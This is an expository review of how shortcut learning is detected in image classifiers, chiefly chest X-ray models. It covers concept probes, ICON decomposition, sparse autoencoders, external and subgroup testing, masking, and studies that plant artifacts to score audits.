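TCAV measures the effect of a direction in the model's activations, and the auditor names the concept that direction is meant to represent. If most of the ruler photographs came from one clinic, the linear classifier in step 3 may have learned that clinic's lighting. The auditor would then report an effect of lighting as an effect of rulers.

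A common safeguard is to check that the linear classifier, or probe, recognises the concept in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this check is weak by training probes only on images that did not contain the concept. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to separate 50 horse-free images that the first had misclassified as horses from other horse-free images. This second probe could only have learned things that tend to accompany horses. Across 148 concepts, such probes recognised the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance.

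The two kinds of probe also found similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from the concept's surroundings. The experiment used a single network, but it shows that a probe's accuracy cannot establish what its direction represents.

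Image backgrounds are one source of the problem. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied directions that mark where in an image a concept appears. Using more than 50 concepts and seven networks, they cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They then measured how much the area each direction marked overlapped with the object's true outline, and compared the results for each type of background with those for a random mixture.

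Backgrounds full of machinery caused the largest drops in overlap, up to 38% for boats with one of the two methods. The researchers were more alarmed by road scenes, because a concept direction that fails there could hide a car's failure to recognise an animal in its path. On roads, the overlap fell by about 11% for boats and 10% for street signs, but it hardly changed for large animals, falling by 0.1% for horses and 2.2% for elephants and rising by 0.2% for cows. The results are much stronger evidence that concept directions pick up backgrounds than that they fail for animals on roads.

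Training the directions on objects with randomised backgrounds produced quite different directions, which worked better on unfamiliar backgrounds and did as well or nearly as well on the original photographs. One new background per image was enough. If a direction trained this way still does badly on some background, the network itself may be at fault. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether such a fault would make the network fail at its task.

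The difficulty remains even when a model is built around named concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that a driving model can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop correctly for both.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Even a direction that matches its name may not affect the output. If a ruler is visible in an image, the early layers of almost any network will carry information about it and a probe will find it there, but later layers may discard that information. In Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray models, the amount of age information the models encoded did not indicate how much their performance depended on age.

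Unlike a probe, TCAV measures how the model's output changes along a concept's direction. But it tests one concept at a time, and concepts overlap. If a brain-scan model relies on sex, and income differs between men and women in the data, the direction for income will partly point towards sex, so income will seem to affect the output.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by analysing all the concepts together. The auditor needs a few hundred images, each annotated for every concept on a list and for the outcome the model predicts. The method then divides up a layer's variance, the total amount by which its activations differ from image to image.

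The method first uses partial least squares, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of units that vary together most strongly. It subtracts that pair from the data and repeats the search until a new pair would add less than 1% of the total shared variation. It then divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts, starting with the concept that has the largest weight and assigning each later concept only the variance that earlier ones have not explained.

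Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variance in some combination of units, income alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 41%. Separate tests would report 40% and 10%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON gives it 40% and leaves income with 1%. After adding up the pairs, the shares satisfy

Σₖ Imp(cₖ) + σ² = 1

where Imp(cₖ) is the share of the layer's variance assigned to concept k or to the outcome, and σ² is the share that nothing on the list explains. Because the shares always add up to 1, an auditor can follow a concept from layer to layer and see whether it survives to the output.

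The order is a convention. If income came first, the same numbers would give income 10% and sex 31%, and the data cannot determine which division is right. Rane and colleagues chose their rule because it reduces false alarms, but it could cause ICON to overlook a shortcut that is closely correlated with a stronger concept.

ICON was tested on simulated images in which only 15 of 100 concepts affected the picture, so the correct answer could be calculated for each of 90 trained networks. On an error scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong), ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers examined, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, scoring 0.14 against 0.15. When irrelevant concepts became more strongly correlated with relevant ones, the importance that linear probes assigned to them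 grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned barely changed.

The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The team inserted an artificial microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images and trained a classifier on each version. As that percentage increased, the share ICON assigned to the lens at the output, relative to the other listed concepts, rose from about 0 to 43%. The team also audited the classifier trained without the lens, using images in which the lens and melanoma were correlated. However strong the correlation, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe assigned it up to 12%. The lens appeared in this classifier's early layers and faded in later ones, but it persisted to the output in a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images.

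Two brain-scan models provided a more realistic test of ICON, with a list of 30 concepts that included health, income and scanner settings. The first model distinguished frequent binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex. When the researchers trained a new model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two thirds of the original advantage over chance disappeared. This is good support for the finding, although sex was already on the list and was an obvious one to check.

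The second model estimated a person's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON assigned 77% of the variance in its output to true age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined. A linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because older participants were more often retired. For six suspect concepts, the researchers assembled test groups in which the concept was no longer correlated with age, and the model's error did not change significantly for any of them. They could not do this for employment status, because the youngest groups contained no retired people. A more sensitive statistical test found no significant link between employment and the output beyond what age and the other suspect concepts explained. It did find small links for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

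About 22% of the variance in that output remained unexplained. This could be due to a concept that nobody listed, or to a listed concept that the network encodes in a way a linear method cannot capture, and ICON's results do not show which. A large unexplained share is a sign that the list may be incomplete, but ICON will not identify hospital markers if they are not on the list.

### Sparse autoencoders

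Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that nobody has listed. They address the problem that single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

It is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first, whose weights stay fixed. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) set out the method in *Driving the Wrong Way*, where they apply it to driving models. An encoder E turns a layer's activations x, a list of d numbers, into a longer list z of m numbers, one for each feature. A dictionary D, which holds one direction for each feature, then rebuilds the activations from z. Training makes the squared error as small as possible:

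‖x − D E(x)‖²

The autoencoder has more features than units and could do this in many uninformative ways, so it also has to keep most features at zero. One option is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z. Another is the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

For example, a layer has two units with activations (3.0, 1.0), and the encoder gives four features the values 0.1, 2.0, 0.3 and 1.5. With k = 2, only the two largest, the second and fourth, are kept. If their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the rebuilt activations are 2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Some features may stop responding to any input during training, and Motzkus and Bernhard add a term to the objective that makes them respond again.

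The features come without names, so an auditor usually names each one by looking at the images or image patches that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. *SALVE* also uses gradient ascent to generate an image of each feature. Both approaches have the weaknesses of feature visualization, so the name is a guess. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments.

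Auditors usually test whether the network uses a feature by switching it off. In the example, setting the fourth feature to zero changes the rebuilt activations from (2.9, 1.2) to (2.0, 0). The auditor feeds both versions into the rest of the network and compares the outputs. Using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, rather than the original activations, avoids mistaking the autoencoder's own error for an effect of the edit. If the fourth feature seems to represent a hospital marker and the pneumonia score drops sharply without it, the auditor has evidence that the network uses whatever that feature encodes. Editing the marker in real X-rays would then test whether the feature does represent the marker.

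If an auditor suppresses a single "marker" feature and sees no change, the model may still be using the marker through other features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments on a classifier that identifies types of aircraft. The image regions associated with selected features often mattered to the prediction, but suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and did not change the classifier's final answers. The evidence was probably spread over several features and positions, so the rest could make up for the loss of one. To test whether a model ignores a marker, an auditor would need to suppress all the features that may carry it together or remove the marker from the image.

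## Which shortcuts does held-out testing find, and which does it miss?

Held-out testing needs no access to a model's internals, so a hospital can test a product even if the manufacturer keeps its workings secret. The simplest version compares the model's scores on an internal test and an external one. Stronger versions split the test images into groups, hide or edit part of each image, or retrain the model under altered conditions.

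### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia stay accurate at outside hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for radiology. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

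Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the same pooled test, which matches the estimate of about 0.86 from the quick formula in the two-hospital example. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but cropping them out would have left many other clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

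The pneumonia network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so its score in Indiana was no worse than its scores within the hospitals that supplied the training data. The pooled score was misleading, and scoring each site separately was enough to show this, as in the two-hospital example.

To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training systems. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only the split of cases between the two systems changed.

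| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the pooled internal test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the one with the highest internal score had the lowest score in Indiana, so a developer who relied on internal testing would have picked the worst one for an outside hospital. The network that scored highest in Indiana had the lowest internal score.

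The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 score is 0.745 to 0.885, and the intervals for all five Indiana scores in the table overlap. The experiment is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal scores, but weaker evidence of how much the shortcut harmed diagnosis elsewhere.

A test with so few cases can also miss a real loss in performance. The score of a network trained only on NIH data fell from 0.750 to 0.695 when it was tested at Mount Sinai, and the score of one trained only on Mount Sinai data fell from 0.802 to 0.756 in Indiana. The drops are similar in size, but only the first was statistically significant.

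### What a drop in the score can mean

Even a precisely measured drop in accuracy does not show that a model relies on a shortcut, because a model that used only real signs of pneumonia could also lose accuracy at a hospital with milder cases or a different labelling standard. The Indiana images all came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai also used a looser labelling standard than the other two systems, with software counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

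Scores can rise for the same reasons. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model trained on carelessly labelled images and tested elsewhere on clear cases chosen by a doctor. The easier test set could offset the drop in score when a shortcut fails, so the external score would look stable despite the failure.

Separating the causes requires a more controlled comparison. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on 300 X-rays from one hospital and one model of Fujifilm machine. They tested it on four sets of 94 images. At a second hospital with the same machine, the AUC was 0.098 below the internal score. With the second hospital's Carestream machine, which processes images differently, it was 0.189 below. With a General Electric machine, which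 also converts X-ray exposure into brightness by a different rule, it was 0.335 below, no better than chance.

Attribution maps did not reveal that the network would fail on images from an unfamiliar machine. In the examples from this network, the maps highlighted the cloudy patches that COVID-19 leaves in the lungs and highlighted nothing in healthy patients. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the real signs of the disease. If they were right, a network can use the correct part of the image and still fail completely on an unfamiliar machine.

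### Comparing patients with and without a chest drain

A subgroup test looks for a particular shortcut by dividing the test images according to whether they contain it. The best-known example involves chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax (collapsed lung). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a publicly available network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist read through the X-rays the network had misclassified and noticed, without needing an attribution map, that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain.

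The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already treated. The network was worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. They compared 300 patients who had a collapsed lung and a drain, and then 300 who had a collapsed lung and no drain, with the same 300 patients who had neither. The AUCs were 0.85 and 0.77. When the comparison patients stay the same, the overall AUC is a weighted average of the two:

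AUC = p × AUC(drain) + (1 − p) × AUC(no drain)

where p is the share of collapsed lungs with a drain. With p at one half this gives 0.81, which is what they measured. In a test set where 80% had drains, the same network would score 0.83, and in an emergency department where nobody had one yet, 0.77.

A gap of this kind does not quite prove that the network uses the drain, because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. Better evidence comes from patients whose lungs have not collapsed. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that among these patients, networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, in both sexes and in more than one dataset.

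The choice of comparison patients matters a great deal. Suppose a network detects drains perfectly and ignores the lungs altogether.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Comparison patients | AUC of a pure drain detector |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 1 |
| No drain | No drain | 0.5 |
| Drain | Drain | 0.5 |
| No drain | Drain | 0 |

A tester who compares only the first two rows will see a large gap, but one who always compares patients of the same drain status, as in the two middle rows, will see none and may wrongly conclude that the network ignores drains. This is a reason for caution about the small gap that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of MedCLIP, a model that learned from both images and reports, and it scored 0.840 for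 patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. Their comparison groups included thousands of patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung.

The sharpest test compares patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on CheXpert images selected so that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most patients without a collapsed lung did not. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, but 0.23 where each patient had only one of the two. An AUC of 0.23 means the network ranked a drained patient without a collapsed lung above an undrained patient with one about 77% of the time. The test set held only 100 images, but a result so far below 0.5 is hard to attribute to chance.

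The network had also learned something about lungs. When Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, the AUC was 0.73 in both comparisons. This adjustment requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain.

These gaps are common but avoidable. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six image-and-text models, and all six scored lower on images without chest drains. But the system in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020), which first locates the lungs and then examines small patches of them, performed about equally well with and without drains.

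Someone still has to think of checking for chest drains. Software can help by grouping images that the network represents similarly and comparing the groups' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on X-rays of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, a difference that a reviewer would probably have noticed. The same method failed to separate bone X-rays with metal implants from those without, as implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

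### Hiding the part that shows the disease

To run a masking test, a tester only has to know where the disease should be visible, not which shortcut the model might be using. The tester covers that area and checks whether the model can still make the diagnosis.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on each of five versions of the data: the full images, images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, images with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, images with only the outlined lungs, and images with only the rectangle. The rectangle matters because blacking out the lungs along their outline still reveals their size and shape.

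Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77, and the networks scored higher than it on every condition. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images without lungs identified 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

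This shows that the images contain clues outside the lungs, but not that a network trained on full images uses them. To test that, the researchers gave masked images to the networks trained on full ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the outlined lungs, where some scores were near or below chance. The comparison is imperfect because fluid around the lung can extend past the outline, and a network may respond oddly to large black areas that were absent from its training images. The result is still worrying, since real signs of lung disease should be mostly in the lungs.

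An external test on the NIH images gave consistent results. The networks trained on images with the lungs masked scored only 0.51 to 0.63, so most of the clues they had learned did not carry over. The networks trained on full images scored 0.56 to 0.72. The external test revealed the failure, and the masking test suggested where in the image to look for the cause.

Masking can't reveal a shortcut that lies inside the diseased region. In the same study, Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the disc covered, the AUC fell, as it should, to 0.58 or lower, compared with 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one class of images, the AUC of the network trained on discs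 alone rose to 1. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. Disc size also varies between populations, so the network could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data.

### Adding one disease to a real X-ray

*RoentMod* introduces an image editor and uses it to look for an unusual shortcut, in which a model treats one disease as evidence of another because sick patients often have several. The test adds one of six conditions to each X-ray that originally showed no disease, then measures how a model's scores for the other conditions change. An ideal model would raise its score for the added condition and change its other scores only for medically related conditions.

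All four published models tested raised their scores for conditions that nobody had asked the editor to add. ElixrB, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks), was among the worst. Its scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 points.

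How much of this was a shortcut depends on how accurately the images were edited. Two readers with radiology training examined 800 edited images and found that about 93% looked realistic. For the six conditions the researchers kept, the requested condition was present in 89% to 99% of images. They dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared only 76% and 70% of the time. But the readers also saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other conditions, so a model that raised its score for an enlarged heart after such an edit may have been right. The editing model had learned from real patients' data and had picked up some of the same correlations as the models it was used to test.

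Some results are harder to explain this way, such as a higher hernia score after the researchers added fluid to the lungs. Retraining also lent the diagnosis some support. A network trained on both real and edited NIH images depended much less on the wrong conditions, and its AUC for hernia on the external PadChest images was 0.898, compared with 0.784 for a similar network trained only on real images. Not every condition improved, and the retrained network had a new tendency to score a second disease too low after detecting a first, because each edited image contained exactly one added disease.

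### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown and colleagues used shortcut testing in their age experiments. The method checks whether a model's performance becomes more unequal across ages as the model encodes age more strongly. It suits attributes such as age, which a tester can't easily edit in an X-ray.

1. The researchers give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share the same internal layers.
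2. During training, they multiply the signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes the information out.
3. They train a network for each of 25 factors, five times each, which gives 125 networks.
4. For each network, they measure how accurately a simple model can read age from the last shared layer, and how unequal the disease predictions are across ages.
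5. They calculate the rank correlation between the two measurements. A clear relationship indicates a shortcut.

To measure the inequality in step 4, they fit curves for how the true and false positive rates change with age, and average the steepness of the two curves. If that average is s, performance changes by a factor of about exp(10s) per decade of age. The models with the exaggerated age gap described earlier had a mean s of 0.0384, which gives exp(0.384) = 1.47, or the 47% difference per decade.

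In the original NIH data, patients with fluid around the lung were on average only about three years older than the rest, and the test found a weak shortcut (a correlation of −0.22, negative because the researchers measured encoding by the error in guessing age). The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when they widened the age gap to 11.2 years by leaving out some patients, and was no longer significant when they removed the gap. The method also found that a network for detecting enlarged hearts in CheXpert images was using signs of the patient's race.

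Developers who relied on AUC alone would have been more likely to choose the wrong data. The AUC was higher with the exaggerated age gap (0.901) than with the original data (0.882) because age had become more useful for predicting the label.

The test requires many rounds of training, so a hospital could not apply it to a finished product. It also requires the attribute to be recorded for every patient, and small age groups can make the measure of inequality unreliable. A significant correlation shows that the training method produces a shortcut, but not how much harm the shortcut does.

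### Shortcuts that survive testing

An external test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Chest drains accompany collapsed lungs almost everywhere, so this shortcut often still works at a new hospital. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert networks on the NIH images, the AUC was 0.81 for patients with drains and 0.66 for those without, a gap about twice as large as on CheXpert. But if the NIH test set had contained only patients with drains, the AUC of 0.81 would have matched the overall score on CheXpert, and the test would not have revealed the shortcut. Portable scanners pose a similar problem, since hospitals everywhere use them for their sickest patients. Recorded drives can similarly mislead developers of driving models, which is one reason to test those models while they control a car in simulation.

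Failures in rare subgroups are hard to detect for a different reason, because they barely affect the overall score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994, which found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total but roughly 4 of the 12 that the network missed. Splitting the results by subgroup reveals such a weakness, but leaves very few cases to measure it with. In one of the tests by Pedersen and colleagues, a group of nearly 11,000 X-rays from one manufacturer's machines included four collapsed lungs, too few for a confidence interval. Even a perfect result on a handful of cases sets only a loose limit on the true failure rate. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers collecting test data to define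 the relevant subgroups and record the information needed to identify them.

Faulty labels can make a shortcut look like a correct answer. Many public collections use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, without anyone checking the images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images labelled positive in the NIH collection were taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded but the label still says pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a model that responds to the chest drain is scored as correct. The study therefore repeated its main test on a separate collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

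The labels that define a subgroup can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues relied partly on drain labels from another network. They inspected five X-rays and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes put patients in the wrong group, which can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one.

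The hardest shortcuts to test for are those that nobody has thought of. Hospitals record age, sex and often the scanner, so testers can divide the images by any of these. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this approach misses properties of the image signal that do not appear in clinical records. Software that flags unusual images doesn't fully solve the problem, because a slight difference in how a scanner produces images can lower accuracy without making any single image look unusual.

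Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify whether a portable X-ray from the Mount Sinai hospital system came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so even a model used only at Mount Sinai could have relied on the department as a shortcut. The researchers later went through the images by hand, and only then discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

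## Do audits find shortcuts that researchers have planted?

When researchers plant a shortcut, they can score an audit against a known answer. They add a feature to the training images of one class, train a model on them, and confirm with an intervention test that the model relies on the feature. They also train a clean model without the planted feature. Flagging the first model counts as a hit, and flagging the clean one counts as a false alarm.

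How far an audit's warnings can be trusted depends on both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. In an invented example, an audit flags 40 of 50 models with a planted shortcut and 15 of 50 clean ones, so it finds 80% of the shortcuts and raises false alarms on 30% of the clean models. If only 10 in every 100 real models relied on such a shortcut, the audit would flag 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so about three quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

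### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. The planted features were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The researchers classed the blur as non-visible. Each feature appeared with only one class, such as pre-puberty in the hand X-rays.

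They tested three families of explanation. The first was attribution maps, made with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. The second was TCAV, the concept attribution method. The third was training point ranking, which ranks training images by their estimated influence on the model's error on a test image.

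The researchers compared attribution maps using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays follow, with "shortcut model" meaning the one trained to rely on the planted feature.

| Maps compared | A good method scores | Tag: three gradient methods | Tag: Guided Backpropagation | Blur: three gradient methods | Blur: Guided Backpropagation |
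|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on images with the feature, against a map of the feature alone | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut model against clean model, on images without the feature | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut model against clean model, on images with the feature | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

An auditor who already suspects the tag can therefore confirm it fairly well from maps of tagged images. The blur hardly shows up at all. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same blur comparison, so this result is less certain than it looks.)

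The maps also raised false alarms. On tagged dog photographs, plain gradient maps from the clean model resembled the tag slightly more (0.76) than maps from the model that relied on it (0.71). A tag is a sharp, high-contrast object, and the maps tended to highlight it whether or not the model used it.

The middle row represents an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert this auditor. Their conclusion is convincing for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the two models. For the other methods, the maps were only weakly similar. Whether that would alarm an auditor depends on how much the maps of two clean models differ, and the measure does not include that baseline.

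When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only the six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, its scores did not differ significantly between the shortcut models and the clean one. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments might have suggested the shortcuts to test for, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

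Training point ranking had a similar limitation. Given a tagged test image, it listed more tagged training images for the shortcut model, but the auditor had to choose a tagged image and notice what the results had in common. A common check on such rankings is the share of listed images that belong to the right class, and this share improved when the model relied on the shortcut.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group but not the other about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

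| What participants saw | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated it a point lower than the clean model, so the explanations may have made them a little uneasy, but not enough to reject it. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They were judging dog breeds, though, and a radiologist might be quicker to distrust a highlighted tag on an X-ray.

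People may also do well without any explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 participants to identify the attributes a model relied on. Participants who only compared images with the model's predictions did better than those given concept-based explanations and about as well as those given counterfactual images, although counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify.

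### Finding artifacts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays and added an artifact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images in both the training and test sets. The artifact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area across the bottom. The AUC rose with the share of positive images that had the artifact and almost reached 1, so the models with the most contaminated training data would have scored best on an internal test.

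The team compared five methods that explain a finished network: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, and the counterfactual method Gifsplanation. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. Attri-Net draws a map of the evidence for each disease, then makes its diagnosis from that map with a simple formula. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network, but an auditor cannot apply it to someone else's finished product.

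Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, takes the tenth of the image with the highest attribution and asks how much of the artifact lies inside it:

sensitivity = (artifact pixels in the top 10%) / (all artifact pixels)

A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random noise would average 0.1. A second measure tested whether the map changed when the artifact was removed. SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall, and the researchers judged both suitable for detecting reliance on a spurious signal. SHAP did very well on tags but poorly on the bright lines, probably because it works with patches of the image, which can cover a small tag completely but fit a thin line badly. Guided Backpropagation gave the artifact about the same attribution whether or not the training data contained it, which resembles the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues reported.

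### Evidence that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each of three planted artifacts (a small square, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the artifact and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is chance.

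The models sorted simple computer-drawn shapes. On one dataset, attribution maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 and influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89. On the other, the maps scored 0.99 to 1.00. That accuracy held even for images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class it accompanied, although people could see nothing wrong with those maps. Planting a shortcut seems to leave traces throughout a model's behaviour, at least in small models trained on toy images.

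Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They compared a set of pure noise with an ideal set of maps that highlighted a planted stripe exactly when they should. When each set was measured against the correct answer on the similarity index, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The divergence score separated them easily, at 0.82 and 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images would score close to zero on the similarity index, so its baseline evidently depends on the images and how they are scaled. Their exact figures deserve less weight than the user study and the intervention tests, which do not depend on the index.

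### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from who knew about the artifact. Sun and colleagues scored each map against a list of the artifact's pixels, which an auditor of a real model does not have. The tag also showed up in Adebayo and colleagues' study when they compared maps with its known position. Neither score measures whether a person who didn't know about the tag would notice it and think it important. Sun and colleagues did not run trials with people, which they name as the next step.

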